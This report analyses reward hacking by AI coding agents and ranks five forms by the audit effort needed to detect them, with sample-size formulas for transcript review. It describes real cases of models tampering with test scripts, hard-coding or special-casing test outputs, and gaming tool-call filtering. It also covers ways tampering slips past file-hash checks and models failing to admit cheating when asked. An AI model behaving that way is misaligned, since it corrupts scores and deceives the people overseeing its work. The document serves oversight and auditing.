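# Ranking forms of specification gaming by how cheaply sampled audits detect them

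## What specification gaming is and why overseers audit by sample

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, occurs when an AI system scores well on a task's measure without doing what the task's designers wanted that measure to reward. Nobody can completely describe good work in a form that a computer can check, so designers choose something countable to stand in for it, such as points in a game, tests passed, or user ratings. That count can rise without the work getting any better. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, gives the example of unit tests, small automatic checks on a piece of code, which stand in for code that works.

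*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, collected about 60 early cases. One came from Coast Runners, a boat-racing video game. The designers wanted the boat to finish the race as quickly as possible, and they also rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the track to help it learn. The boat went in circles, hitting the same blocks over and over. Krakovna and colleagues compare such behaviour to that of a student who gets the right answers by copying another student's homework but learns nothing.

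A case from early 2026 is harder to spot. Composer, a coding model made by the code editor company Cursor, acts by issuing tool calls, which are structured requests to read a file or run a command. Cursor's training system discarded any attempt that contained an invalid tool call. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer learned to emit a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded attempt could never earn a negative reward. The engineers fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Anyone who watched the boat for a minute would have known that something was wrong, but a single broken tool call looks like an ordinary mistake. The sign of gaming is that the broken calls cluster on hard tasks.

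Neither case requires a motive. The US standards agency NIST likewise judges solutions in evaluations by whether they violate the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. This makes auditing easier, because a reviewer needs to know the task's purpose but doesn't have to determine what happened inside the system. This approach also suits audits because asking models about their behaviour reveals little. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models hacking exercises with fixed limits, and every model it checked for cheating tried to cheat in some attempts. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the models did not reliably acknowledge this when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time.

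### How a coding agent earns its score

Software is well suited to automatic scoring because a computer can run the code and check whether it works. A coding agent is a language model joined to a program that lets it act. The model proposes a command, the program runs it and returns the output, and the loop continues until the model replies without calling a tool. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) calls this program the harness. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this kind of harness, an agent harness, from an evaluation harness. In this report, "harness" always means the evaluation harness, which is the program, test files and settings that run a task and compute its score.

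Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, describe a typical set-up. Each of their 1,000 repository tasks gives the agent a real software project, frozen at one version, and a request for a change. When the agent finishes, the harness runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the original code and pass on a correct solution, check the requested change. Pass-to-pass tests check that whatever worked before still works. The reward is the share of fail-to-pass tests that the solution passes, but it drops to zero if any pass-to-pass test fails. An agent that satisfies 3 of 12 requested checks earns 0.25, while one that satisfies all 12 but breaks one of 100 existing behaviours earns nothing. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark built from real bug reports, gives no partial credit, so a solution has to fix the failing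 tests without breaking the others.

An agent can see or run visible tests while it works. These usually include the project's own test suite, which sits in the repository. Held-out tests, such as the fail-to-pass tests in Mehta and colleagues' tasks, are unavailable until the agent has finished. Holding tests out makes it harder to write code that does nothing but pass them, but specification gaming is still possible. Gui lists tampering with tests, special treatment of test inputs and an early exit that reports success among the known ways to collect the reward. An agent may also look for the finished solution.

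An episode is one attempt at one task, and the transcript is its full record, including the system's messages, tool calls and their outputs. Anthropic's guide distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the attempt ends. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Coding harnesses mostly score the outcome by running tests on the final code, without considering how the code was produced. Two episodes can therefore get the same score even if only one solved the problem. To tell them apart, an auditor usually has to read the transcript.

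### Why gaming matters more in training

A gamed evaluation score misleads anyone who relies on it. It also makes comparisons unfair, as NIST points out, because models that keep to the intent of the task are at a disadvantage against models that do not.

Reinforcement learning has a model attempt many tasks and adjusts it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Gui points out that this reinforces any behaviour that satisfies the reward, just as it would reinforce a real solution. In the method that Mehta and colleagues use, the model makes eight attempts at each task, and the training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average of the eight. If seven honest attempts earn nothing and one finds a trick that makes the tests pass, only the trick scores above the average, so training on that task reinforces only the trick. This is more likely on hard tasks, where honest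 attempts rarely succeed. Jackson and colleagues remark that in simulated training a model that cheats "simply posts a higher score", with nothing outside the benchmark to contradict it.

Experiments and production runs both show this process. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes tests in which some models found exploits by chance, received a reward and then used them more. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports a case from the training of a commercial model. Cursor deleted features from working codebases and trained the model to rewrite them, with the existing tests as the reward. In one episode the model found a leftover cache from a type-checking program, worked out its format and recovered a deleted function's signature (its name and inputs). Cursor found this with automated monitoring tools.

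Models that learn to game some tasks may also start to misbehave in other ways. Rogero recounts an Anthropic study in which models that learned to reward hack became far more prone to other unwanted behaviour, including deception and sabotage of safety research. This is a reason to find gaming early in a run, but that is also when gaming is rarest and a small sample is most likely to miss it.

### Why nobody reads everything

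Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, cite evaluation runs that use 100 million to 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) per task and conclude that manual review is infeasible at that scale. If a token averages three-quarters of a word and a person reads 250 words a minute, both rough assumptions, one reader would need 5,000 hours to read 100 million tokens, which is more than two years of full-time work.

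Those runs are extreme, and ordinary training episodes are shorter and far more numerous. According to *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open model, a coding episode takes tens or hundreds of tool calls before the test suite sets the reward. On DeepSWE, a benchmark that asks for new features in existing projects, Mehta and colleagues counted a median of 150 steps per task before training and 98 after. Cursor mentions single attempts of hundreds of thousands of tokens. At the reading speed above, 200,000 tokens take ten hours to read.

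Reviewers skim some transcripts. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) advises reading some in full and only the start and end of others. But even with skimming, reviewing every transcript is impractical, as a worked example shows.

A training run of 10,000 episodes, used here as an example, is modest in size. Mehta and colleagues' run had 108 rounds of 128 attempts each, or 13,824 episodes. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) drew its reinforcement learning data from 5,543 episodes on 183 tasks. At the upper end, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports 2,048 attempts per round for 40 to 50 rounds, or about 80,000 to 100,000 attempts at code repair, though without an agent working in a loop.

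Suppose three people review the run, each with 35 hours a week for reading, and an episode takes half an hour, which is generous for long transcripts. Reading the whole run would take 5,000 hours, or about 48 weeks for the team. In one week they can read 210 episodes, roughly 2% of the run. They have to determine whether a given form of gaming is present in the 10,000 episodes.

A sampled audit is a close review of some episodes, chosen by a stated rule, to learn about all of them. The simplest rule is to draw episodes at random, which gives each one the same chance of selection and so allows conclusions about the whole run. Dubois and colleagues also describe strategic rules, such as picking successful attempts that took suspiciously few steps. Auditors may find gaming sooner with such a rule, but the share of gamed episodes in a sample chosen this way is a poor estimate of their share in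 the run.

A week of reading random episodes is much more likely to uncover gaming that is common than gaming that is rare. If gaming occurs in one episode in 20, the team should expect about ten cases in its sample of 210. If it occurs in one in 1,000, the run contains ten cases, and the sample will include none of them about four times in five. Three reviewers could then read carefully for a week, find nothing, and wrongly conclude that they have no gaming to worry about.

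### What an audit can use and what sets its cost

Besides reading episodes, the team can run full-coverage checks, which are automatic checks inexpensive enough to run on every episode. One example is comparing the test files before and after the agent's work. According to Anthropic's guide, code-based checks are fast, low-cost and reproducible, but brittle when something valid doesn't match the expected pattern. A fixed pattern can also miss unwanted behaviour. Dubois and colleagues searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" to find episodes in which a model had refused its task. The search found a few but missed others, because models worded their refusals in many different ways.

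An AI judge is a language model that is given an episode's transcript and asked whether it contains gaming. It can handle varied wording and review far more episodes than people can. However, it costs more than a simple check, its answers can vary between runs, and it needs calibration against human judgement. AISI revised its own AI monitor several times to reduce false accusations, then tested it on cheating that staff had identified by hand to estimate how much it missed. AISI still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds and reviews transcripts manually before publishing capability results.

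That leaves human review, which Anthropic's guide calls the gold standard, but it takes money and time. It is also imperfect. Mohl and colleagues found that their reviewers reasonably disagreed about what counted as a violation, and warn that people may overlook violations in long transcripts full of code.

Four quantities determine how much work a sampled audit takes. One is prevalence, the share of episodes in which a given form of gaming occurs. If pupils copied ten of the 200 pieces of homework a teacher collected, the prevalence of copying is 5%. Prevalence can change as models change. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

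Suppose next that the teacher reads all 200 and recognises eight of the ten copies. Her sensitivity is 80%, and her miss rate is the remaining 20%. For an audit, sensitivity is the chance that a reviewer who examines a gamed episode recognises the gaming. It matters because sampling a gamed episode doesn't help if the reviewer reads it and misses the gaming.

The teacher also suspects 19 of the 190 honest pupils, a false alarm rate of 10%. Of the 27 pupils she suspects in total, only eight copied. When honest work greatly outnumbers gamed work, even a careful reviewer may raise more false alarms than true ones. The last quantity is time. At five minutes a piece, reading her pile takes almost 17 hours, and each suspicion takes longer than five minutes to check.

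If 1% of the training run's 10,000 episodes contain gaming, an AI judge with the teacher's error rates that examines them all will flag 80 gamed episodes and 990 honest ones. At half an hour per flag, the three reviewers would need 535 hours between them to check every flag, or about five weeks. If they only want to know whether any gaming occurred, they can expect to confirm a case after about seven hours, since about one flag in 13 is real, provided they recognise gaming on sight. If they read episodes at random without the judge, the expected time rises to about 50 hours, because only one episode in 100 contains gaming.

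The figures are invented, but they show why the team must decide what it wants to find out before it plans its reading. If it wants to know whether a form of gaming is present, the useful measure is audit time, which is the reviewing time needed for a 95% chance of confirming at least one case when the form occurs at a stated prevalence. A 95% chance requires more reading than the averages above, and a short formula gives the difference. Audit time does not measure harm, so a form that a reviewer can confirm in a morning may still do more damage than one that takes a month to find.

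## Five forms of gaming, ordered by the evidence that reveals them

Sensitivity and reading time, two of the quantities that set audit time, depend on what the reviewer has to look at. A computer can spot an edited test file in a fraction of a second, but a solution that passes the tests and fails elsewhere may look fine even to someone who has read every line. The table defines five forms of gaming and gives the minimum evidence a reviewer needs to recognise each.

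| Form | Definition | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer tampering | Changing or disabling the harness so that it reports a better score | A comparison of protected files before and after the episode |
| Answer retrieval | Finding the answer, the hidden tests or a known solution instead of working it out | The log of the agent's actions |
| Hard-coding | Writing the expected outputs for known test inputs into the solution | The submitted code |
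| Measurement gaming | Leaving the harness intact but exploiting how it measures | The submitted code, plus knowledge of how the harness computes the score |
| Test overfitting | Submitting a solution that looks like a real attempt and passes the visible tests but fails the task in general | New tests, plus knowledge of what the task was for |

An invented task shows how the five forms differ. An agent has to write a program that finds the shortest route between any two towns on a map. The harness tests the program on ten visible pairs of towns and ten held-out pairs, and gives extra credit for speed. If the agent edits the test script so that every route counts as correct, that is scorer tampering. If it copies a reference program left in a folder by mistake, that is answer retrieval. A program that contains the ten visible pairs and their route lengths is hard-coded. If the timer starts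 only when the harness requests a route, a program that works out every route while it loads earns the extra credit without being any faster, which is measurement gaming. A program that always moves to the nearest unvisited town might find the shortest route on the small test maps but go wrong on larger ones, which is test overfitting.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A program can catch changes to the harness by computing a hash of each protected file before and after the episode. A hash is a short code that changes whenever the file's contents do. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, ran this check on the test script and test data in every episode of an experiment with coding agents. The check needs no reader, but it covers only the files on its list. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*,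 point out that SWE-bench restores known test files before grading but leaves any new file the agent has created, which the test program may load automatically. An agent can also put the tampering in the solution itself. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) covers three known mechanisms, one of which is an object that counts as equal to whatever the harness compares it with. Comparing protected files would miss that object, so someone has to search the submitted code.

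A copied solution can be flawless, so the code alone may not reveal the copying. The evidence is in the log, for example a download or a command that opens a file, and interpreting it takes judgement. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small coding agent from Microsoft Research and the rubric used to check it for gaming on SWE-bench Verified. The software projects in that benchmark can contain saved changes from both before and after the version the agent has to repair. Reading an older change to find out when a bug arose is debugging, but reading the later change that fixed the bug gives the agent the answer. The commands look much alike, and according to the rubric, the date of the change is the best way to tell them apart. Simple search rules flagged 546 of 2,499 transcripts as suspicious, and an AI judge confirmed gaming in only 31 of them.

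Answer retrieval does not include reading the visible tests, which the agent is allowed to do. It also excludes solutions that a model remembers from its training data, because remembering leaves no action in the log for a reviewer to find.

A reviewer can see hard-coded answers in the solution without reading the log. Measurement gaming is also visible in the solution, but it is harder to recognise. For example, computing every route while the program loads looks like good engineering to a reviewer who does not know when the timer starts.

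A reviewer who knows the harness and reads the code may still miss test overfitting. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) presents a benchmark of contest programming problems in which agents can easily cheat. In three cases, a solution from Anthropic's Claude Code passed both the visible and the held-out tests without solving the general problem. To expose such a solution, someone who knows which inputs the task was meant to cover has to write tests that the harness lacks.

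The table's order reflects a hypothesis that audit time rises from scorer tampering at the top to test overfitting at the bottom. This is plausible because a computer can compare files, while a log or a piece of code usually needs interpretation, and writing new tests means redoing part of the task. But hard-coding may be quicker to confirm than answer retrieval, because a log of 200,000 tokens takes far longer to read than a solution of a hundred lines. Prevalence could also change the order. If nobody has set up the file comparison, reviewers may need more hours to find rare tampering than to find common overfitting. Confirming the order would require figures on prevalence, miss rates and reading time.

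### Where the definitions draw the line

Gabor and colleagues gave each agent a folder with the problem statement, a solution template, the visible test cases and the script that runs them. The agent could edit all of these files. Some of the agents' behavior was hard to classify.

In five or six episodes (the paper gives both numbers), Google's Gemini CLI wrote a correct solution, passed the tests, and then deleted the test script. Gabor and colleagues suspect that training had taught the model to clean up its own test files. They call the deletions misaligned behaviour but not reward hacking, because they did not improve the agent's performance. For the same reason, the deletions are not scorer tampering. A file comparison would still flag every deletion, and someone would have to review and dismiss these false alarms.

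In another episode, Gemini edited the test script after its first attempt to run the tests failed. In its reasoning, it attributed the failure to how the script handled input and output, but its edit also removed the time limit. The submitted solution was correct and passed the original script. Gabor and colleagues counted this episode as reward hacking. It is not scorer tampering by the definition in the table, because the harness reported no better score than the solution deserved.

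Like Gabor and colleagues, Gomez counts any edit to the test files as hacking, whether or not the solution is right. This rule leaves little room for argument, researchers can set it before they see any results, and it matches the policies that companies give to agents, which forbid acts rather than outcomes. But it gives a much higher count than a rule that includes only unearned passes. On nine problems with defective tests, agents edited test files in 95 episodes. The solution was correct in 70 of these, and the edited harness passed a wrong solution in only 10. In the other 15, the solution was wrong but did not pass, or nobody could establish what had happened. The defective tests probably raise the share of harmless edits, since an agent whose correct answer keeps failing has a reason to change the test. Even so, a published tampering rate is hard to use unless readers know whether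 it counts edits or unearned passes.

In Kim and colleagues' rubric, a behaviour is "present" if the agent did it and "effective" if it could plausibly have changed the score. If an agent weakens a test that the harness later restores, the behaviour is present but ineffective. Specification gaming requires an effect on the score, so it excludes failed attempts and harmless edits, though an auditor will want to note them.

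An automatic check can help to establish the effect. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* counts a submission as a confirmed hack only if it meets three conditions:

- a search of the code finds one of the known mechanisms
- the submission passes the ordinary harness
- the submission fails a stricter harness.

Neither the code search nor a failure on the stricter harness is enough evidence alone. The suspicious code may never run, or the solution may be correct anyway, and a submission can fail the harness for unrelated reasons.

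Some cases of apparent hard-coding are doubtful. In one EvilGenie problem, the tests demanded an exact number of decimals, which varied from answer to answer for no good reason. An agent's program calculated the right number, compared it with a list of values from the tests and printed it in the matching format. An AI judge flagged the program, but Gabor and colleagues overruled the judge because the list affected only the formatting. Without its list, the program would still calculate the right number but might print it with the wrong number of decimals, whereas a hard-coded program would have no answer to print.

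That test does not work for precomputed tables, because many honest programs depend on them. A calendar program may store the number of days in each month and would fail without those numbers. Gabor and colleagues' instructions to their AI judge describe returning precomputed answers as a possibly valid optimisation. A table suggests gaming when it covers only the visible test inputs and the task includes others. The calendar program's table covers all twelve months, so it has no such gap.

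An agent may also correct a test that is wrong. Nine of EvilGenie's 154 problems had tests that rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. Gabor and colleagues accept that "fixing" such a test so that it accepts every correct answer may be harmless or even desirable. The fair comparison is with the score that a sound harness would give. A sound harness would pass a correct solution, so correcting the test is not gaming. If the instructions forbade any change to the tests, the agent has broken a rule, and the auditor should report that separately. The agent should also disclose the change, but Gomez found a disclosure in only three of the 95 submitted answers.

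However, following a wrong test can be gaming. One faulty test in EvilGenie expected an answer containing a zero, although the problem asked for positive integers. OpenAI's GPT-5 added special code to give the wrong answer that the test required. Gabor and colleagues judged this to be reward hacking because the model chose passing the tests over writing a correct program. In the five-form classification, it is test overfitting, not hard-coding, because the code applied a rule that suited the tests rather than looking up a stored output.

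Test overfitting has the least certain boundary of the five, because an honest attempt with a bug can also pass the visible tests and fail others. Kim and colleagues ask whether a change repairs the fault in general or only steers the reported example around it. In one of their examples, a fix switched to a different method for matrices with five or more rows, exactly the size at which the reported failure began. A solution is overfitted, then, if it relies on something that is true of the tests but not guaranteed by the task, such as small maps in the route-finding example. Reviewers will still disagree about some cases, which is another reason to expect this form to take a lot of work to confirm.

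### How published classifications sort gaming

Gabor and colleagues instead classify gaming by how the agent got past the tests. Their three types are hard-coded test cases, a modified testing procedure, and heuristic solutions, which work on many or all of the tests without solving the problem. They count hard-coding and most changes to the tests as reward hacking, and consider heuristics a grey area. They leave out answer retrieval and measurement gaming, which suits their benchmark because agents had no web search and earned no extra credit for speed.

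*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) divides hacks much more finely, into 54 subcategories within ten categories. Its dataset, TRACE, contains 517 transcripts. The categories are based on what the hack targets, which can be the evaluation infrastructure, the solution code, the sources of information or the runtime system. Three software engineers labelled the transcripts independently and agreed well on the type of hack, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). The five forms have not yet been tested this way. Sorting by target sometimes gives a hack a category that doesn't match where its evidence is found. For instance, TRACE puts hard-coded test outputs under evaluation infrastructure, although a reviewer would find them in the solution. TRACE also includes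 padding such as needless comments and blank lines, which is gaming only where some measure rewards it.

Deshpande and colleagues distinguish syntactic hacks, which exploit the mechanics of an evaluation and tend to leave recognisable patterns, from semantic hacks, which defeat the intent behind a requirement and take more thought to find. This comes close to ordering hacks by the evidence that reveals them. They class timing exploits as syntactic and information leakage as semantic. If they are right that semantic hacks are harder to find, measurement gaming may belong higher in this section's order and answer retrieval lower.

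*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines eleven public datasets under six categories: output style gaming, sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts), evaluation gaming, environment exploitation, reward tampering and deception. It sorts them by the type and target of the behaviour, and warns that their order does not reflect severity. Evaluation gaming alone has subcategories that correspond to all five forms, from test modification to coverage gaming, which in TRACE means writing only the code that the tests exercise. One broad category makes it easier to compare detectors across datasets, but an auditor who learns that 1% of episodes contain evaluation gaming cannot tell whether to compare files or write new tests.

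Wang and colleagues classify flaws in benchmarks, not the behaviour of agents. They reviewed reported incidents and found eight recurring patterns:

- the agent and the evaluator share an environment
- the answers come with the test
- the evaluator runs the agent's input as code
- an AI judge can mistake text in an answer for instructions
- the scorer matches text too loosely
- the scoring logic has gaps
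- the evaluator trusts output that the agent can alter
- the agent has more permissions than it needs.

A harness can have any of these flaws without an agent ever exploiting it, so the list helps show which forms of gaming are possible but not how often they occur. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) sorts forms of gaming into levels by what a system exploits, including the surface features of an answer, the evaluator and the environment. It associates manipulation of the environment with more capable systems.

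The next table matches the five forms to the nearest published classes. The matches are approximate and follow from comparing the definitions.

| Form | Gabor and colleagues | Deshpande and colleagues | Quan and colleagues | Flaws in Wang and colleagues that permit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer tampering | Modified testing procedure | Test modification, some runtime manipulation | Reward tampering, environment exploitation, part of evaluation gaming | Shared environment, running input as code, trusting alterable output |
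| Answer retrieval | None | Tool abuse, information leakage | Part of evaluation gaming, some deception | Answers that come with the test |
| Hard-coding | Hard-coded test cases | Test case targeting | Part of evaluation gaming | None specific |
| Measurement gaming | None | Complexity gaming, style manipulation, some timing exploits | Output style gaming, part of evaluation gaming | Loose matching, gaps in scoring logic, judges open to instructions |
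| Test overfitting | Heuristic solutions | Coverage gaming | Part of evaluation gaming | Nearest is gaps in scoring logic |

### Why the order follows evidence and not harm

Ordering the forms by intent would again require judging the agent's motive. The Gemini deletions show that this is hard, because an agent may run the same command to tidy up or to destroy evidence.

The case for ordering the forms by harm is better. Audits exist to prevent damage, and a team that ranks by audit effort could spend its week on edited test files while faulty code that passed its tests goes into use. Quan and colleagues concede a related weakness in their own benchmark, whose yes-or-no labels do not capture the differences in severity that a team needs to set priorities.

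The form of gaming does not determine how much harm it does. A hard-coded answer does little damage in a programming exercise but could do a great deal in the software of a medical pump, though the same evidence reveals it in both. If the ranking measures only the effort of detection, each team can add its own judgement of harm. Suppose that scorer tampering takes two hours to confirm and test overfitting takes 60, and that a team considers a case of overfitting 50 times as harmful. Looking for overfitting is then the better use of the team's time, even though each case takes 30 times as long to confirm.

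Anyone who worries mainly about harm also needs to know that a week of audits without findings may be good evidence against common tampering but almost no evidence against overfitting. The objection is right that the order shouldn't be used as a work plan, since a form of gaming isn't worth looking for first just because it is easy to find.

### Episodes with more than one form

An agent might find the hidden tests, copy their expected outputs into its solution and then disable a check that still fails. This episode counts once each towards the prevalence of answer retrieval, hard-coding and scorer tampering, so the separate figures can add up to more than the share of episodes that contain gaming. If 30 of 1,000 episodes contain tampering and 20 contain hard-coding, including 10 that contain both, the prevalences are 3% and 2%, but only 4% of episodes contain gaming.

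Studies that give each episode a single label arrive at different numbers. Gabor and colleagues put every run in one category. Quan and colleagues use a dataset from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which some transcripts have several labels. They chose one label for each of these by a fixed order of priority that puts sabotage before hard-coding. If the invented run followed a similar rule with tampering first, the recorded prevalence of hard-coding would drop from 2% to 1%, and an auditor would plan about twice as much reading as necessary to find it. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by assessing each behaviour independently and then naming one as primary.

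In TRACE, about 39% of instances have more than one type of hack, and the most common pair is a modified test with code aimed at particular test cases. Deshpande and colleagues instructed a language model to write the transcripts, which people then checked. The overlap partly reflects that process, so the figure is a poor guide to real training runs. Their types are also narrower than the five forms, so some pairs fall within a single form.

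Overlap between forms can also distort an audit. If an episode contains both an edited test file and an overfitted solution, the file comparison will flag the episode at once, but a reviewer who confirms the edit and moves on will miss the overfitting. Unless reviewers check every flagged episode for all five forms, the forms that take longest to recognise will appear rarer than they are.

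## How many episodes an audit must read

If 1% of episodes contain gaming, reviewers who never miss it need to read 100 random episodes on average to find their first case. But a team that reads 100 has a 37% chance of finding none. For a 95% chance of finding at least one case, it must read 299, or more if its reviewers miss some cases.

### The chance of at least one catch

Let p be the prevalence of a form of gaming and s the reviewer's sensitivity. A random episode leads to a catch only if it contains gaming and the reviewer recognises it, which has probability p × s, or ps. The chance of no catch is therefore 1 − ps for one episode and (1 − ps)^n for n episodes, which gives:

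chance of at least one catch = 1 − (1 − ps)^n

To find how many episodes it must read, a team sets this chance to 0.95 and solves for n:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ps)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the team rounds n up. When ps is small, ln(1 − ps) is close to −ps, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is roughly 3/(ps). Halving either the prevalence or the sensitivity therefore about doubles the number of episodes the team must read. The table shows n for some typical values.

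| Prevalence | Sensitivity 100% | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 199 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 998 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 | 9,985 |

*Important formulae for surveillance* (Sergeant, 2012) gives the same formula for surveys of animal disease, where p is the share of infected animals and s is the sensitivity of the test. It requires that the sample be less than about a tenth of the population and that the test never give a false positive.

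With perfect sensitivity, n is about 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. Financial auditors use the same reasoning in discovery sampling, a search for at least one error. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US audit regulator PCAOB, gives an example in which the auditor can tolerate errors in up to 5% of items. If a sample of 60 items contains no errors, the auditor may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is acceptably low. The rule of three gives the same sample size, 3/0.05 = 60.

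The 95% target is a convention. The IAEA, the international agency that inspects nuclear material, commonly plans for 20%, 50% or 90%. Raising the target from 95% to 99% increases n by about 54% for every form of gaming, so the target affects how long an audit takes but hardly changes which forms take longest.

A team that finds no gaming can use the formula in reverse to calculate the highest prevalence it had a 5% chance of missing, which is (1 − 0.05^(1/n))/s. The three reviewers who read 210 random episodes in a week can therefore put the prevalence below 1.4% if they never miss gaming, but only below 4.7% if they recognise 30% of it. In a run of 10,000 episodes, those limits correspond to roughly 140 and 470 gamed episodes. The plant-health organisation NAPPO likewise explains to pest inspectors that sampling can never prove that a pest is absent, only that it is rarer than some stated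 level.

### Published sample sizes for transcripts

Mohl and colleagues did this calculation for AI benchmarks, to find how many transcripts someone must review, without finding a flaw, to rule out a flaw rate of 5% with 95% confidence. They assumed that people recognise 80% of flaws and that their AI judges, which they call scanners, recognise 50%. They got about 75 transcripts for people and 120 for scanners, close to the 74 and 119 that the formula gives.

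The published figures for a stricter limit of 2.5% are too low. They are 99 transcripts for a reviewer who misses nothing and 199 for a scanner with 50% sensitivity, but the formula gives 119 and 239. The published figures match a limit of 3%, perhaps because somebody rounded 0.025 to 0.03. A team that uses them has a 92% chance, rather than 95%, of catching a flaw that occurs in 2.5% of transcripts.

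The error is small compared with the uncertainty about sensitivity. The 80% and 50% are planning assumptions, and the scanners' measured sensitivity later varied widely with the model and the type of flaw. If people recognised only 30% of flaws, they would need to read 199 transcripts instead of 75 to rule out a rate of 5%.

### From episodes to hours

Audit time is the number of episodes multiplied by the reading time for each, plus the time spent dismissing false alarms. Let t be the reading time per episode, f the false alarm rate and c the time it takes to dismiss one false alarm. A share 1 − p of the sample is honest, and a share f of those honest episodes raises an alarm, so:

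audit time = n × (t + (1 − p) × f × c)

In a hypothetical example that ignores false alarms for now, two forms of gaming each appear in 1% of episodes. Reviewers recognise the obvious form 98% of the time and need two minutes per episode. They recognise the subtle form 30% of the time and need 30 minutes per episode. An audit must read 305 episodes to catch the obvious form, which takes about 10 hours, and 998 episodes to catch the subtle form, which takes 499 hours.

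The subtle form therefore takes about 49 times as long. Combining each sensitivity with each reading time shows how much of the difference comes from misses and how much from slow reading.

| Sensitivity | Episodes | At 2 minutes each | At 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 305 | 10 hours | 153 hours |
| 30% | 998 | 33 hours | 499 hours |

In this example, misses multiply the audit time by 3.3 and slow reading multiplies it by 15. A tool that cut reading time to two minutes per episode without affecting sensitivity would save 466 hours, while training that raised sensitivity to 98% would save 346.

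Faster reading usually misses more cases. Since n is roughly 3/(ps), audit time is roughly 3t/(ps). At a given prevalence, a team should therefore compare methods by t/s, the reading time divided by the sensitivity. Suppose a careful reading takes 30 minutes and reveals 80% of cases, while skimming takes five minutes and reveals 20%. At a prevalence of 1%, careful readers need 373 episodes and 187 hours, while skimmers need 1,497 episodes but only 125 hours. Skimming is then the better way to find one case, provided the run is large enough and the skimmers raise few false alarms.

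False alarms add proportionally more time to an audit when episodes are quick to read. If 10% of honest episodes raise an alarm and each takes half an hour to dismiss, the obvious form produces about 30 false alarms, which add 15 hours to the original 10. The subtle form produces about 99, which add 49 hours to 499. The totals are 25 and 548 hours, so the subtle form takes 22 times as long instead of 49. A ranking that ignored false alarms would therefore overstate the advantage of quick checks.

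### Flags that nobody checks

The formula for n holds only if someone checks every flag and dismisses the false ones. Mohl and colleagues state this assumption and warn that a fully automated audit would need a much larger sample.

An audit that relies on the AI judge from the earlier example needs a much larger sample, because the judge recognises only 80% of gaming and wrongly flags 10% of honest episodes. If 1% of episodes contain gaming, the judge flags 10.7% of all episodes, and if none do, it flags 10%. A single flag therefore doesn't show that the run contains gaming, and the team has to tell a flag rate of 10.7% from one of 10%. By a standard calculation that allows a 5% chance of error in each direction, this takes about 20,500 episodes, more than twice as many as the run contains. If people check every flag, 373 episodes are enough.

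Surveys of animal disease have the same problem with imperfect tests. *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease* (Cameron and Baldock, 1998) reports that until the late 1990s most of these surveys assumed a perfect test, an infinite population, or both, and calls these assumptions virtually always invalid. AusVet's *FreeCalc*, an online calculator based on the paper's method, takes the population size and the test's error rates and returns a sample size and a cut-point. The cut-point is the largest number of positive results at which the survey's organisers can still treat the population as free of disease. An audit that relies on unchecked flags also needs a cut-point.

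### Small runs

In a small run, each honest episode a reviewer reads makes the next one more likely to contain gaming. Suppose 10 of a run's 1,000 episodes are gamed and the reviewer misses nothing. The chance that the first episode is honest is 990/1,000. If it is, the chance for the second is 989/999, and so on. The product of these chances first drops below 5% at the 258th episode, whereas the simple formula requires 299.

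A shortcut avoids the long multiplication. For a run of N episodes, d of them gamed, Sergeant gives the approximation:

n = (N/s) × (1 − 0.05^(1/d))

In the example this gives 259, one more than the exact answer. The IAEA plans its inspections with the same formula, but without s. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* reports that the agency's version never exceeds the exact number by more than three items in any case relevant to its inspections.

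The correction hardly matters in larger runs. With 100 gamed episodes in 10,000, the approximation gives 296, against 299 from the simple formula.

The size of the run also limits what an audit can achieve. If reviewers read every episode once, their chance of catching at least one gamed episode is 1 − (1 − s)^d, which is 83% with five gamed episodes (d) and a sensitivity (s) of 30%. A team that wants 95% then has to improve its sensitivity or reread episodes, because no unread ones remain. Rereading helps only if a later reviewer might notice what an earlier one missed.

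### Gaming that reviewers cannot recognise

If s is zero, reviewers will catch nothing no matter how many episodes they read. For example, reviewers looking for copied solutions could read the submitted code of all 10,000 episodes and find none, while a reviewer with the logs might find the copying in an afternoon.

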